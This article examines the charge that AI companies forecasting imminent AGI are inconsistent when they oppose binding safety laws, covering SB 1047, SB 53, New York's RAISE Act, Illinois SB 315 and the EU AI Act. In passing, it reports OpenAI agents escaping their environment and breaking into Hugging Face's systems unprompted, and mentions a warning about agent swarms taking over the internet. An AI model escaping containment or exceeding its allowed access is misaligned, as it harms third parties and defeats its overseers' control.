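# The inconsistency charge against AI companies that predict imminent AGI yet oppose binding rules

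## The laws in dispute and the terms of the argument

Several companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have said publicly that AI as capable as a person may be only a few years away. Some of them have also opposed laws meant to keep such systems safe, calling the laws premature or the dangers speculative. The inconsistency charge is the critics' claim that a company that expects human-level AI within years is in no position to call a safety law premature. Most of the argument has taken place in American state legislatures since 2024, over a handful of bills.

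OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is a good example of a developer that predicts imminent artificial general intelligence (AGI) but opposes binding rules, though its record is mixed. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) lists it with Google and Meta among the developers that mobilized against SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic harm from the largest AI models. By September 2026, OpenAI's leaders were speaking openly of AGI's arrival, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. In the same article, New York state legislator Alex Bores pointed to the company's efforts to weaken or defeat bills in Massachusetts and other states that would make developers hire outside auditors. But that spring OpenAI had endorsed an Illinois bill that included the same kind of audit, according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*.

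### The terms

By OpenAI's definition, AGI means AI systems that act with a high degree of independence and do better than people at "most economically valuable work". Because the definition is about work, a machine could meet it without being conscious or resembling a human mind. The definition does not specify how much work counts as "most" or who decides when a system has met the standard. Companies also define AGI differently, so two forecasts of AGI by the same year may refer to different things.

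The American laws avoid this problem by leaving out AGI and using computing power and revenue to decide which companies they cover. The laws enacted by California, New York and Illinois apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, and all set the threshold at a model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year is a large frontier developer and has most of the duties. Only large developers can be fined for breaking the safety provisions. A frontier developer with less revenue must still publish a short report on each new frontier model, but it does not face such a fine if it fails to.

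A binding rule is a legal duty with a penalty for breaking it. A voluntary commitment is a public safety promise that no law enforces, such as those that leading AI companies made to the White House in 2023. The newer state laws combine the two. By 2025 the major developers were already publishing frameworks, documents that explain how they test their models for dangerous abilities and what they will do if they find any. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA's archive of AI laws, reproduces the findings in which California's legislators acknowledged this practice but said that some developers reported too little, and too inconsistently, to protect the public. SB 53 therefore requires every large developer to publish a framework and comply with it. The company still writes the contents, but once it has published them, the state can fine it for not following them.

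In a third-party audit, an outside body checks whether a developer follows its safety duties. Under the Illinois law, the auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the statute, including the framework the developer wrote for itself. The auditor does not certify that a model is safe, and in principle a company with an undemanding framework could pass. Such an audit also differs from a safety test by an outside laboratory. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outside testers but does not require an audit.

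Preemption is a federal measure that overrides or blocks state laws. Congress could preempt state AI laws by passing a statute. President Trump took a less direct route on December 11, 2025, when he signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a law firm alert. The order does not cancel any state law by itself. If Congress did pass a preempting statute, SB 53 would yield to it under its own terms.

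### The laws

California produced the strictest of the American bills first. SB 1047 (SB stands for Senate Bill) covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million worth of computing to train, together with expensive modifications of them. Its central duty concerned the danger of the model itself. Under the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a developer could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. The bill counted the following as critical harms:

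- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- mass casualties or damage on the same scale from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does what would be a crime if a person did it
- other harms of comparable gravity

Developers also had to be able to shut a model down completely, write and follow a safety protocol, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026.

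SB 1047 tied its maximum fines to the cost of the computing used to train the model. If a violation caused death, injury, theft or harm to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the state attorney general could seek up to 10 percent of that cost for a first violation and up to 30 percent for a later one. The maximums would be about $10 million and $30 million for a model just over the cost threshold, and $100 million and $300 million for a model that cost $1 billion to train.

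People disagreed about how burdensome the bill was. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) argued that the bill mostly spelled out the duty of reasonable care that AI developers already had under negligence law, and that it did not cover startups and academics unless they spent enormous sums on computing. An earlier draft also let the attorney general sue over negligent practices before any harm was imminent, but late amendments removed that power. Both houses passed the bill at the end of August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

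Exactly a year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Large frontier developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. All frontier developers must publish a report with each new frontier model. They must also tell the state's emergency office about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It took effect on January 1, 2026 (DWT, 2025).

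SB 53 dropped the ban on unreasonably risky releases, the shutdown duty and the audit requirement. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, a draft of the bill would have required audits from 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow large enough to do the work. SB 53 also lowered the fines. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold and a smaller share for a bigger company.

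New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act started out close to SB 1047 and ended close to SB 53. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* defines critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025, on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The amendments repealed and replaced the original article. They cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for a repeat, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. They also added the $500 million revenue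 threshold.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* borrows from California's SB 53, down to the wording. One sentence of legislative intent is identical except that "and" replaces "but". New York added a 72-hour deadline for developers to report critical safety incidents and an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, funded by fees on developers, to oversee developers. The sponsors emphasized these additions in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025). However, the New York law lacks California's whistleblower protections for employees who report dangers.

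Illinois restored the audit requirement when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the third state law of its kind and the first to require independent audits. Its thresholds and definition of catastrophic risk match California's, and its 72-hour deadline matches New York's. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the findings. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor start on January 1, 2028.

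The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. One chapter covers general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and applies to American companies that offer such models in Europe. Providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that models above 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, pose "systemic risk". Providers of models with that status must also test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties began to apply on August 2, 2025, and the Act scheduled the European Commission's power to fine providers to begin a year later.

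| Law | Whom or what it covers | Yearly outside audit | Maximum fine | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training compute | From 2026 | 10%, then 30%, of the model's training compute cost | Vetoed September 29, 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | No | $1 million per violation | In force |
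| New York RAISE Act | As SB 53 | No | $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As SB 53 | From 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose rules | Providers of general-purpose models; more duties above 10²⁵ operations | No | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force |

The inconsistency charge depends partly on which of these measures a company opposed. SB 1047 would have forbidden some releases outright, which none of the three state laws that governors signed does. Under those laws, a developer that finds its model dangerous and discloses this as required may still release it unless its own framework rules that out. A company could therefore oppose SB 1047 and accept SB 53 without changing its views, because SB 53 requires much less.

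### December 2026

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI safety. Politico described Congress as deadlocked in the spring of 2026. When Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July, he complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass anything similar, the Springfield Business Journal reported. In September, Axios wrote that the Trump administration had largely resisted binding regulation. Of the three state laws, only California's is in force, and New York's and Illinois's are due to take effect in January. No American developer has to hire an auditor before 2028.

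Some executives already speak of AGI as if it is here or nearly here. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, spoke of AGI's arrival, as did OpenAI's leaders. The release came weeks after OpenAI agents had escaped their intended environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The legislators behind the California, New York and Illinois laws responded by asking the leading companies to agree among themselves, with outside verification, to pace the development of more powerful models until safety research catches up. They stressed in the California State Senate's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* that such a pact would not replace legislation. The commitment would be voluntary, however, and none of the three laws would have let a state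 order the companies to slow down.

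## The charge and what it would prove

Several of the clearest statements of the inconsistency charge date from August 2024, when California's SB 1047 was close to its final votes. In *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, published in The Nation, Lovely (2024) contrasted AI companies' claims about their technology with their response to the bill. If the top companies were right, Lovely wrote, human-level AI could arrive within five years and human extinction was possible. Their leaders had also called for regulation. But once there was a bill to vote on, the companies and their trade groups said that it was too soon to regulate, or that they wanted regulation but "just not this regulation".

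The people who said "too soon" mostly argued that too little was known. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, called the bill premature because the science of AI safety was still in its infancy. An industry lobbyist told Lovely that AI was evolving rapidly, whereas the airline industry had established best practices. Lovely agreed that nobody knew the best way to build powerful AI safely, but objected that the companies were cautious only about rules while they raced to build more powerful systems. Toner (2024), in *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, made the same point to a Senate subcommittee a month later. Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, said that companies often say it is too early to regulate because the science is young, yet keep finding the money and talent to build more capable AI.

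*Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill* (Lessig, 2024) appeared in The Nation two weeks after Lovely's article. Lessig, a law professor at Harvard, noted that every company building models of this size would say it already had safety protocols. SB 1047 would have made those protocols binding and protected employees who reported violations. In his words, the bill "makes real what the companies say they are already doing". He argued against relying on the companies' promises alone because some people in the industry considered the existing guidelines inadequate, and whistleblowers had revealed that some companies were not following their own protocols. He concluded that the bill's opponents wanted safety to remain optional.

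Lessig also answered members of Congress who had dismissed the dangers as hypothetical. A hypothetical danger could be one that cannot happen, like time travel, or one that has not happened yet. Most people who discuss severe AI risks assign them a probability, such as 10 percent in 10 years. The members had also complained of a lack of scientific evidence that advanced models had caused mass casualties. Lessig replied that nobody claimed they had, and that the bill was meant to prevent such harm.

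### The letter from OpenAI's former employees

OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter to its author, state senator Scott Wiener, on August 21. OpenAI (2024) argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because they affect national security and competition with China. It also warned that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener responded that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That was nearly true, since OpenAI objected to giving enforcement to the state attorney general and a new state board, but not to any particular safety duty.

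Two researchers who had resigned from the company replied the next day in a letter to Governor Newsom and the leaders of the legislature. Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, wrote that OpenAI's complaints did not seem to be in good faith, and answered them one by one:

- OpenAI pointed to federal efforts that were already under way. Saunders and Kokotajlo said that these did not protect whistleblowers and would not stop a company from releasing a product that would foreseeably cause a catastrophe.
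- OpenAI wanted federal rules instead of state ones. They said that Congress had made clear it would not pass meaningful AI regulation, and that it could still override California's law if it ever did.
- OpenAI warned that developers would leave California. They said that the company had made a similar threat over the EU's AI Act and had not carried it out. Leaving would not help anyway, because the bill covered any developer doing business in the state.
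- OpenAI cited its voluntary commitments. They said that developers had already largely agreed to the bill's requirements, at the White House and at an international summit in Seoul, and that the bill would mainly make them show the public they were keeping their word.

Saunders and Kokotajlo also said that OpenAI had deployed GPT-4 in India in violation of its own safety procedures and had pressed departing employees to give up the right to criticize it or lose their vested equity. In their view, the only reason these failures had not led to a catastrophe was that nobody had yet built a truly dangerous system. They contrasted OpenAI with its rival Anthropic, which had raised specific concerns about the bill, asked for amendments and then judged it probably beneficial.

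According to Business Insider's *Former OpenAI researchers warn of 'catastrophic harm'* (2024), an OpenAI spokesperson said the company strongly disagreed with this "mischaracterization of our position" and referred reporters to the August 21 letter. But OpenAI had written that letter before its former employees made their accusations, and did not explain in it why a company that had made these promises should object to a law requiring much the same. Kokotajlo told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that as of 2022 the plan at OpenAI and across the industry had been to use voluntary commitments as a template for legislation. He called the company's opposition to SB 1047 "a betrayal of the plan".

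### Three complaints

The critics were making three complaints, often in the same paragraph:

- **Timing:** the company says that AGI is near, yet it calls a safety law premature.
- **Support:** the company says that it wants regulation, yet it opposes every actual bill.
- **Promises:** the company has promised to take certain safety steps, yet it opposes a law that would require them.

Only the complaint about timing is the inconsistency charge in the strict sense. The other two do not depend on a forecast, so a company that expected AGI in fifty years could still deserve both. Marcus, a writer on AI who had testified to the Senate alongside OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made both in *The misguided backlash against California’s SB-1047* without mentioning AGI. He pointed out that seven companies had promised President Biden that they would test their products for safety, and asked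 whether being held to that promise would ruin them.

To prove the complaint about timing, critics have to show that the same speaker both predicted imminent AGI and called regulation premature, which is harder than it sounds. In its letter on SB 1047, OpenAI did not call the bill premature or the dangers speculative. Its main objection, that this was a federal matter, would apply to a state law passed in any year. OpenAI did say it shared Lofgren's concerns, but the passages it quoted were about companies leaving California, not the state of the science.

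Some of those who called SB 1047 premature had not forecast imminent AGI. *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) calls the bill's requirements premature, but the Chamber, the country's main business lobby, does not build AI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and one of the bill's loudest opponents, thought AGI was decades away, so he could have called the bill premature without contradicting himself.

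Lovely partly closed this gap by pointing to trade groups. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all belonged to TechNet, which opposed the bill. Krabbe and Walton (1993), in *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!*, note that a critic can attribute a view to an opponent based on the opponent's past statements, actions or membership of a group. But membership is weak evidence, and the companies' individual records are a better guide. Anthropic belonged to TechNet and still came to regard the amended bill as probably worth having.

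To show that a company doesn't support binding rules, critics need a pattern, because a company that rejects one bill may have good reasons to prefer another. OpenAI named three federal bills it backed, which by its own description would support a new federal AI safety institute, widen access to AI research resources and strengthen the AI workforce. None of that would impose a safety duty on OpenAI, which helps the critics' case. By the summer of 2026 the companies' position had moved. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a federal agency with the power to block a model's release, while Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed other forms of oversight. These proposals make it hard to accuse the executives of calling all regulation premature, but critics can still ask whether they support the bills that legislators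 actually introduce.

One answer to the complaint about promises is that a company can be willing to do something and still object to being forced to do it. SB 1047 also went beyond the promises. It would have let the attorney general sue a company over whether a risk was unreasonable, and even Saunders and Kokotajlo claimed only that developers had "largely" agreed to its contents. Still, a company that fully intends to keep a promise loses little when the promise becomes a duty, apart from paperwork and some legal risk. Fighting hard against the duty is therefore some evidence that the company wants to be free to change its mind. Saunders and Kokotajlo drew roughly this conclusion when they said that OpenAI's opposition raised questions about the strength of its commitments.

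### The argument about timing, step by step

The complaint about timing can be written out as follows:

1. The company says that AGI will probably arrive within a few years.
2. The company says that AGI could cause a catastrophe unless developers take adequate precautions.
3. If something that could cause a catastrophe will probably arrive within a few years, lawmakers should pass binding safety rules now.
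4. The company says that it is too early for lawmakers to pass binding safety rules.
5. Therefore, the company's statements cannot all be true.

Critics can document premises 1, 2 and 4 with quotations. The companies have not stated premise 3, and critics usually leave it out because it seems obvious. Without it, a company's statements do not conflict.

Toner came close to stating the premise. She told the Senate that human-level AI in the next decade or two was a real possibility that "necessitates significant preparatory action now", even if the shortest forecasts were wrong. This version requires a weaker forecast than premise 1, so it still applies to a company that says AGI is only possible, or may take fifteen years. But the laws it supports are less ambitious. Toner recommended what she called light-touch measures, including transparency requirements, audits for some systems and whistleblower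 protections, along with preparations for stricter oversight later.

The best reason to accept premise 3 is that laws are slow to take effect. In Illinois, for example, the audit duty begins about a year and a half after the governor signed the law. Saunders (2024), in *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, told the same Senate hearing that AGI could plausibly arrive in as little as three years and that nobody knew how to make it safe. If he was right about the three years, a legislature that waited for AGI before drafting a law would almost certainly be too late.

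However, premise 3 assumes that lawmakers know enough to write a rule that would reduce the danger, that the legislature in question is the right one to write it, and that the rule would not do more harm than good. A company can deny any of these assumptions and still stand by its forecast. The argument also supports only "binding safety rules" in general, not SB 1047 in particular.

Calling a law "premature" can mean that the danger is still far away, which a company that expects AGI within five years cannot easily say. It can also mean that nobody knows yet what a good law would require, which is how Lofgren and the lobbyist both used the word. A company that gives this second reason is not contradicting its forecast. The forecast may even support the reason, since rules for a fast-changing technology can go out of date quickly. Whether ignorance is a good reason to wait is a separate question.

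Lovely's remark about the race helps the critics. If people know too little about AI safety to write rules, they presumably also know too little to be confident that the next model is safe to release. A company that cites this ignorance against a law, but not against its own releases, applies a double standard.

The usual defense is that a company that slows down alone will fall behind its competitors. *Tu Quoque Arguments and the Significance of Hypocrisy* (Aikin 2008) describes a similar case, in which a passenger on a train being robbed says that everyone should rush the robber, but stays seated because anyone who does it alone will be shot. The passenger is not a hypocrite, and a company can likewise sincerely believe that everyone should be more careful while it races ahead. This defends building AI, but it is a weak reason to oppose a law, because a law that binds all the competitors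 is like the passengers getting up together. To use it against SB 1047, a company would have to add that the law would not reach some important competitors, such as those in China.

Some executives have also backed away from premise 2. Altman once described the worst case for AI as "lights out for all of us", but said in November 2023 that he did not think humanity would go extinct and expected things to go very well. Someone who thinks AGI is both near and safe can call safety laws unnecessary without contradiction, though an executive who previously warned of the dangers would have to explain why his view changed.

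### What an inconsistency proves

If a company has said all of these things and premise 3 is true, it has to give something up. Lumer (2011), in *Subjunctive Tu quoque Arguments*, argues that pointing out a contradiction is a legitimate request for the speaker to retract at least one of the claims, but that it does not show which one is false. Critics want the company to admit that the law is not premature, but the company could also resolve the contradiction by withdrawing its forecast and continuing to oppose the law. Legislators would then have one less reason to act.

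Someone who skips this step risks committing the tu quoque fallacy, which is to reject a claim because the person making it does not live up to it. Walton (2010), in *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme*, uses the example of a child who answers "You smoke yourself" when his mother tells him not to smoke. The child would be wrong to conclude that her argument is worthless, since smoking is just as unhealthy whoever says so, but he would have reason to doubt that she is sincere. Walton calls the mismatch between her words and her actions a pragmatic inconsistency. She may be able to explain it, for example by saying that she has tried to quit but is addicted, which is also a good reason for the child not to start.

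Likewise, an AI company's arguments against a bill may be sound even if the company is being hypocritical, and the bill may be bad even if the company opposes it for selfish reasons. Walton suggests several questions for judging such accusations. Has the critic shown that the person holds both positions? Can the person explain the conflict? Does the person's argument depend on their credibility? Is the critic saying only that the person is less credible, or that their conclusion is false?

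Evidence that a company is insincere should matter more when its argument depends on trust. OpenAI argued that the federal government has more expertise than California in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Anyone can check that without trusting OpenAI, so evidence of insincerity should count for little against it. Such evidence should count for a lot when the company tells legislators that voluntary commitments reinforce its existing safety practices, because outsiders cannot see most of what happens inside the company and have to take much of this on trust.

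Aikin adds that for a charge of hypocrisy to damage a speaker's authority, the speaker's words and actions should concern similar circumstances and be close together in time, because people change their minds, and the behavior should be a habit rather than a single lapse. Saunders and Kokotajlo compared Altman's call for government intervention, in testimony to Congress in May 2023, with OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 fifteen months later, which is fairly close. OpenAI could say that the circumstances were different, since Altman had been talking to Congress and SB 1047 was a state bill. But Saunders and Kokotajlo also claimed that Congress would not act, and if they were right, OpenAI was in practice choosing between a state law and no law.

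A company's inconsistency can count in favor of a law in one way. Some people accuse Al Gore of hypocrisy for flying while campaigning against climate change. Aikin replies that if even Gore, who is motivated and has every means to avoid flying, cannot avoid it, this shows how badly society needs alternatives. A critic could make a similar argument about an AI company that sincerely fears its technology and still races to build it. Toner said that her time on OpenAI's board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line", and that policymakers therefore had to step in. Saunders said that the whole industry had the same incentives. This is a real argument for binding rules, and it does not require anyone at the company to be lying. But it rests on evidence about how companies behave under commercial pressure, and both witnesses knew OpenAI best.

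### The dilemma about sincerity

Critics can also put the charge as a dilemma. If the company believes its forecast, a safety law is not premature, and if it doesn't, the company is misleading its investors and the public.

Critics disagree about which is true. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* treats talk of AGI as a kind of myth that makes the technology seem inevitable and gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the AI that already affects people. When OpenAI and Anthropic sharpened their warnings in June 2026, as both were preparing to sell shares to the public, some critics called the warnings fear-mongering or a calculated attempt to win over investors, according to The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026).

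Lovely's December 2024 essay *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, published in his newsletter Obsolete, argues that the leading founders mostly mean what they say. In early 2015, months before OpenAI was founded and years before it had anything to sell, Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Most heads of the largest technology companies also profit from AI, yet they play down the danger. If frightening people were good for business, more of them would presumably do it. Lovely also found that Altman and Amodei had become more optimistic in public as their companies grew, and he suspected that fear of regulation was an important reason. These points are fairly good evidence that the warnings are not purely marketing. They are weaker evidence about the dates in the forecasts, because a person can truly fear AGI and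 still exaggerate how soon it will come.

The dilemma is also a little unfair, as Krabbe and Walton show with the example of a coal company director discussing acid rain. If she says the problem is exaggerated, people will accuse her of protecting the company. If she says it is serious, they will ask why she works there. Krabbe and Walton treat such an attack as a reasonable challenge that the speaker must have a chance to answer, perhaps by citing an independent investigation. An AI executive is in much the same position, and can be accused of hyping the product by warning about AGI or of guarding profits by offering reassurance.

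A company that believes its forecast can escape the first half of the dilemma by rejecting premise 3. It can say that the law would not help, or that the wrong government is passing it. Some executives may be fatalistic. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the chief executives' fears were sincere and that they would like something to step in and defuse the race, but that they generally did not believe this was possible, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. Fatalism could explain why they keep building, but it is a poor reason to lobby against a bill, since someone who thinks a law is futile has little cause to spend money fighting it unless the law would also be costly.

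The second half of the dilemma assumes that if a company is being insincere, it must be insincere about its forecast, but it could just as well be insincere about its objection to the law. A company might honestly expect AGI within three years, want no rules at all, and call the law "premature" because that sounds better, which would mislead legislators but not investors.

A company's forecasts and its lobbying may also come from different people. Toner said that AGI was "an entirely serious goal" for the scientists and engineers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo told Fortune that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained increasing influence over which research on AGI's risks the company published. If researchers make the forecasts and lobbyists write the letters to legislators, the company can contradict itself even though everyone involved says what they believe. Its leaders,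 who are responsible for both, would still have failed, but they would not have deceived investors.

Even a badly wrong forecast is not necessarily misleading in law. Predictions about AGI are largely opinions, and the US Supreme Court limited liability for opinions in a 2015 case about the pharmacy company Omnicare. According to Law Journal Newsletters (2023), an opinion can mislead investors only if the speaker does not hold it, it contains a false statement of fact, or the speaker leaves out important facts that make it misleading. The law firm Paul, Weiss explains that the Omnicare investors' claim of false statements failed because they did not dispute that the company honestly held its opinions. A company's lobbying against safety laws might be evidence that it does not believe its forecast, but it would hardly be enough by itself, because there are many other explanations for such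 lobbying.

This became a practical matter in October 2026, when Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. The company told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also warned that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Ortutay counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335. These warnings do not prove that Anthropic is sincere, because companies have to disclose such risks and have good reason to list too many. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, complained that Anthropic had mentioned existential risk only briefly and had played down the danger to sound like a normal company.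 A month earlier, Amodei had warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet.

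## The first reply: the science is too uncertain to write good rules

The companies' first reply is that nobody yet knows what a safety law should require, so an early law could contain a mistake that is hard to correct. Suppose a legislature orders developers to run a particular test before they release a model, and the test turns out to miss the danger. Developers pass the test and release the model. They have wasted staff time, the public believes the model has been properly checked, and the requirement stays in force until the legislature changes it. If AGI is as close as the companies predict, the mistake is worse, because there is less time to find a test that works.

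Some evidence suggests that existing tests are this bad. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites a study which found that many benchmarks meant to measure how harmless AI systems are tracked a model's general capabilities more than anything else. A law that set a minimum score on one of these benchmarks could have rewarded developers for making their models more powerful. Casper and colleagues still think the reply fails against a large class of rules.

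### The letters against SB 1047

Meta made the point most bluntly. In a 2024 letter to Wiener, Meta vice president Rob Sherman criticized the bill for "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. He wrote that there were no benchmarks for the kind of safety testing the bill called for, and that companies and governments were still working out which ones to use.

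SB 1047 told developers to follow guidance from industry and from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. In her letter of August 7, 2024, Lofgren wrote that this guidance did not exist yet, and that there were no standardized evaluations that could reliably show that a model could cause a critical harm (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She still supported the bill's whistleblower protections and its plans for public research computing, neither of which requires anyone to know how to test a model.

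Lofgren also complained that the bill focused on hypothetical dangers and neglected demonstrable ones, such as discrimination and misinformation. Better tests would not resolve this separate objection. She repeated it when Newsom vetoed the bill, saying that any framework for AI risk "should be based on empirical data" (House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024)).

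Two business groups used similar words for weaker arguments. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the bill's requirements premature and said in the same sentence that they would duplicate federal efforts. These complaints are hard to reconcile, because if the federal government was already doing the same thing, the Chamber can hardly have meant that nobody knew how to do it. Its letter does not describe the state of safety science and is mostly about economic growth and open-source software.

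NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, and seven other organizations asked Newsom to veto the bill. They called the harms "entirely theoretical" because nobody had yet used an AI model to cause mass casualties, and they cited research concluding that models like ChatGPT cannot acquire new skills on their own and so pose no existential threat (NetChoice, 2024). A company that predicts imminent AGI cannot consistently make this argument.

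The coalition wanted the law to punish people who misuse AI and to leave model development alone. Such a law would not deal with damage that an AI system does without a human culprit, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 without anyone telling them to.

### Anthropic and enforcement before harm

Anthropic's objection is harder to dismiss because the company put its forecast and its doubts in the same letter. On July 23, 2024, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of a California Assembly committee that AI systems were mostly not yet capable of catastrophic harm, but that there was "a strong likelihood that they will be in the near future". It added that regulation was needed because private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage the danger, but it declined to support the bill as it stood.

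Anthropic mainly objected to what it called pre-harm enforcement. Under that version of the bill, a developer's safety protocol had to include enough testing to give "reasonable assurance" that the model would not cause a catastrophe. If the protocol fell short, the state could sue for large penalties even if no harm had occurred. Anthropic thought this might suit a mature industry, but that best practices in AI safety were still a matter of original research and the state might be wrong about what worked.

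Anthropic's leaders had spent months drafting its Responsible Scaling Policy, a framework that ties stricter safety measures to more dangerous capabilities. When they first applied the policy to a product launch, they found many ambiguities. Drawing on this experience, Anthropic wrote that such plans were "wet clay" and that a law that prescribed too much now risked "locking the industry in" to poor practices.

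Anthropic proposed this instead:

- Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have to publish a safety plan, but the state would not decide what was in it.
- Before any harm occurred, the state could act only against a developer that failed to publish or carry out its plan, made false statements about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe.
- After a catastrophe, a developer would share liability if its plan fell short of best practice in a way that contributed to the harm.

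This position is consistent. But Anthropic also reported that it had used its own policy for two major launches and found it both effective and "a reasonable burden" for companies of this size. So it could not, and did not, claim that nobody knew how to do anything useful about the danger. Its argument is a reason not to have a state agency write the plan, but it doesn't excuse a developer from having one.

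The proposal's weak point is that it relies on liability after the fact. A catastrophe could easily cause more damage than a company could pay for, so the threat of a lawsuit deters less than it should. A court would also have to decide what best practice had been. People might know more by then, but the catastrophe would already have happened.

The legislature adopted many of Anthropic's suggestions in August. The attorney general could still ask a court for an order against a developer before any harm, a power Anthropic (2024) described as "substantially narrower" than the earlier ones but "still a vector for overreach". Amodei now leaned toward the bill. On his reasoning, immature science was a reason to pass the right kind of law. According to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024), he thought strict early legislation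 might be premature, but a law that required safety plans and tied them to liability would push companies to invest in safety science.

SB 53 later took much the same approach to safety plans. Its 15-day deadline for reporting most safety incidents also matches what Anthropic asked for in July 2024, when it objected to a 72-hour deadline.

### Wiener's answer to Lofgren

Wiener replied to Lofgren four days after her letter. He disputed that there were no standards, since NIST had just issued a detailed draft on the misuse of powerful models and the leading developers had made safety commitments in Seoul. The bill referred to NIST's guidance and industry best practice instead of listing tests, so its requirements would change as knowledge improved. He also denied that the dangers were far-fetched, pointing out that OpenAI and Anthropic had both identified help with chemical, biological or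 nuclear weapons as a potential threat from their own models. He argued that legislators would never pass anything if they waited for completely clear standards.

Events since then support his last point. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at maximum speed for much longer, Axios reported. Two years of waiting had not settled the science of AI safety, so anyone who had opposed SB 1047 because the science was in its infancy could have made the same objection again, when the models were far more capable.

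But flexible wording can leave developers unsure what the law requires. In his August 2024 essay *SB 1047 is Amended*, the policy analyst Dean Ball complained that the bill's compliance standards were murky. For example, developers had to guard against a model giving "precise instructions" for a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Ball wrote that, depending on what "precise" means, users could already trick nearly every model into doing that, and that a developer would have to wait for a court to find out.

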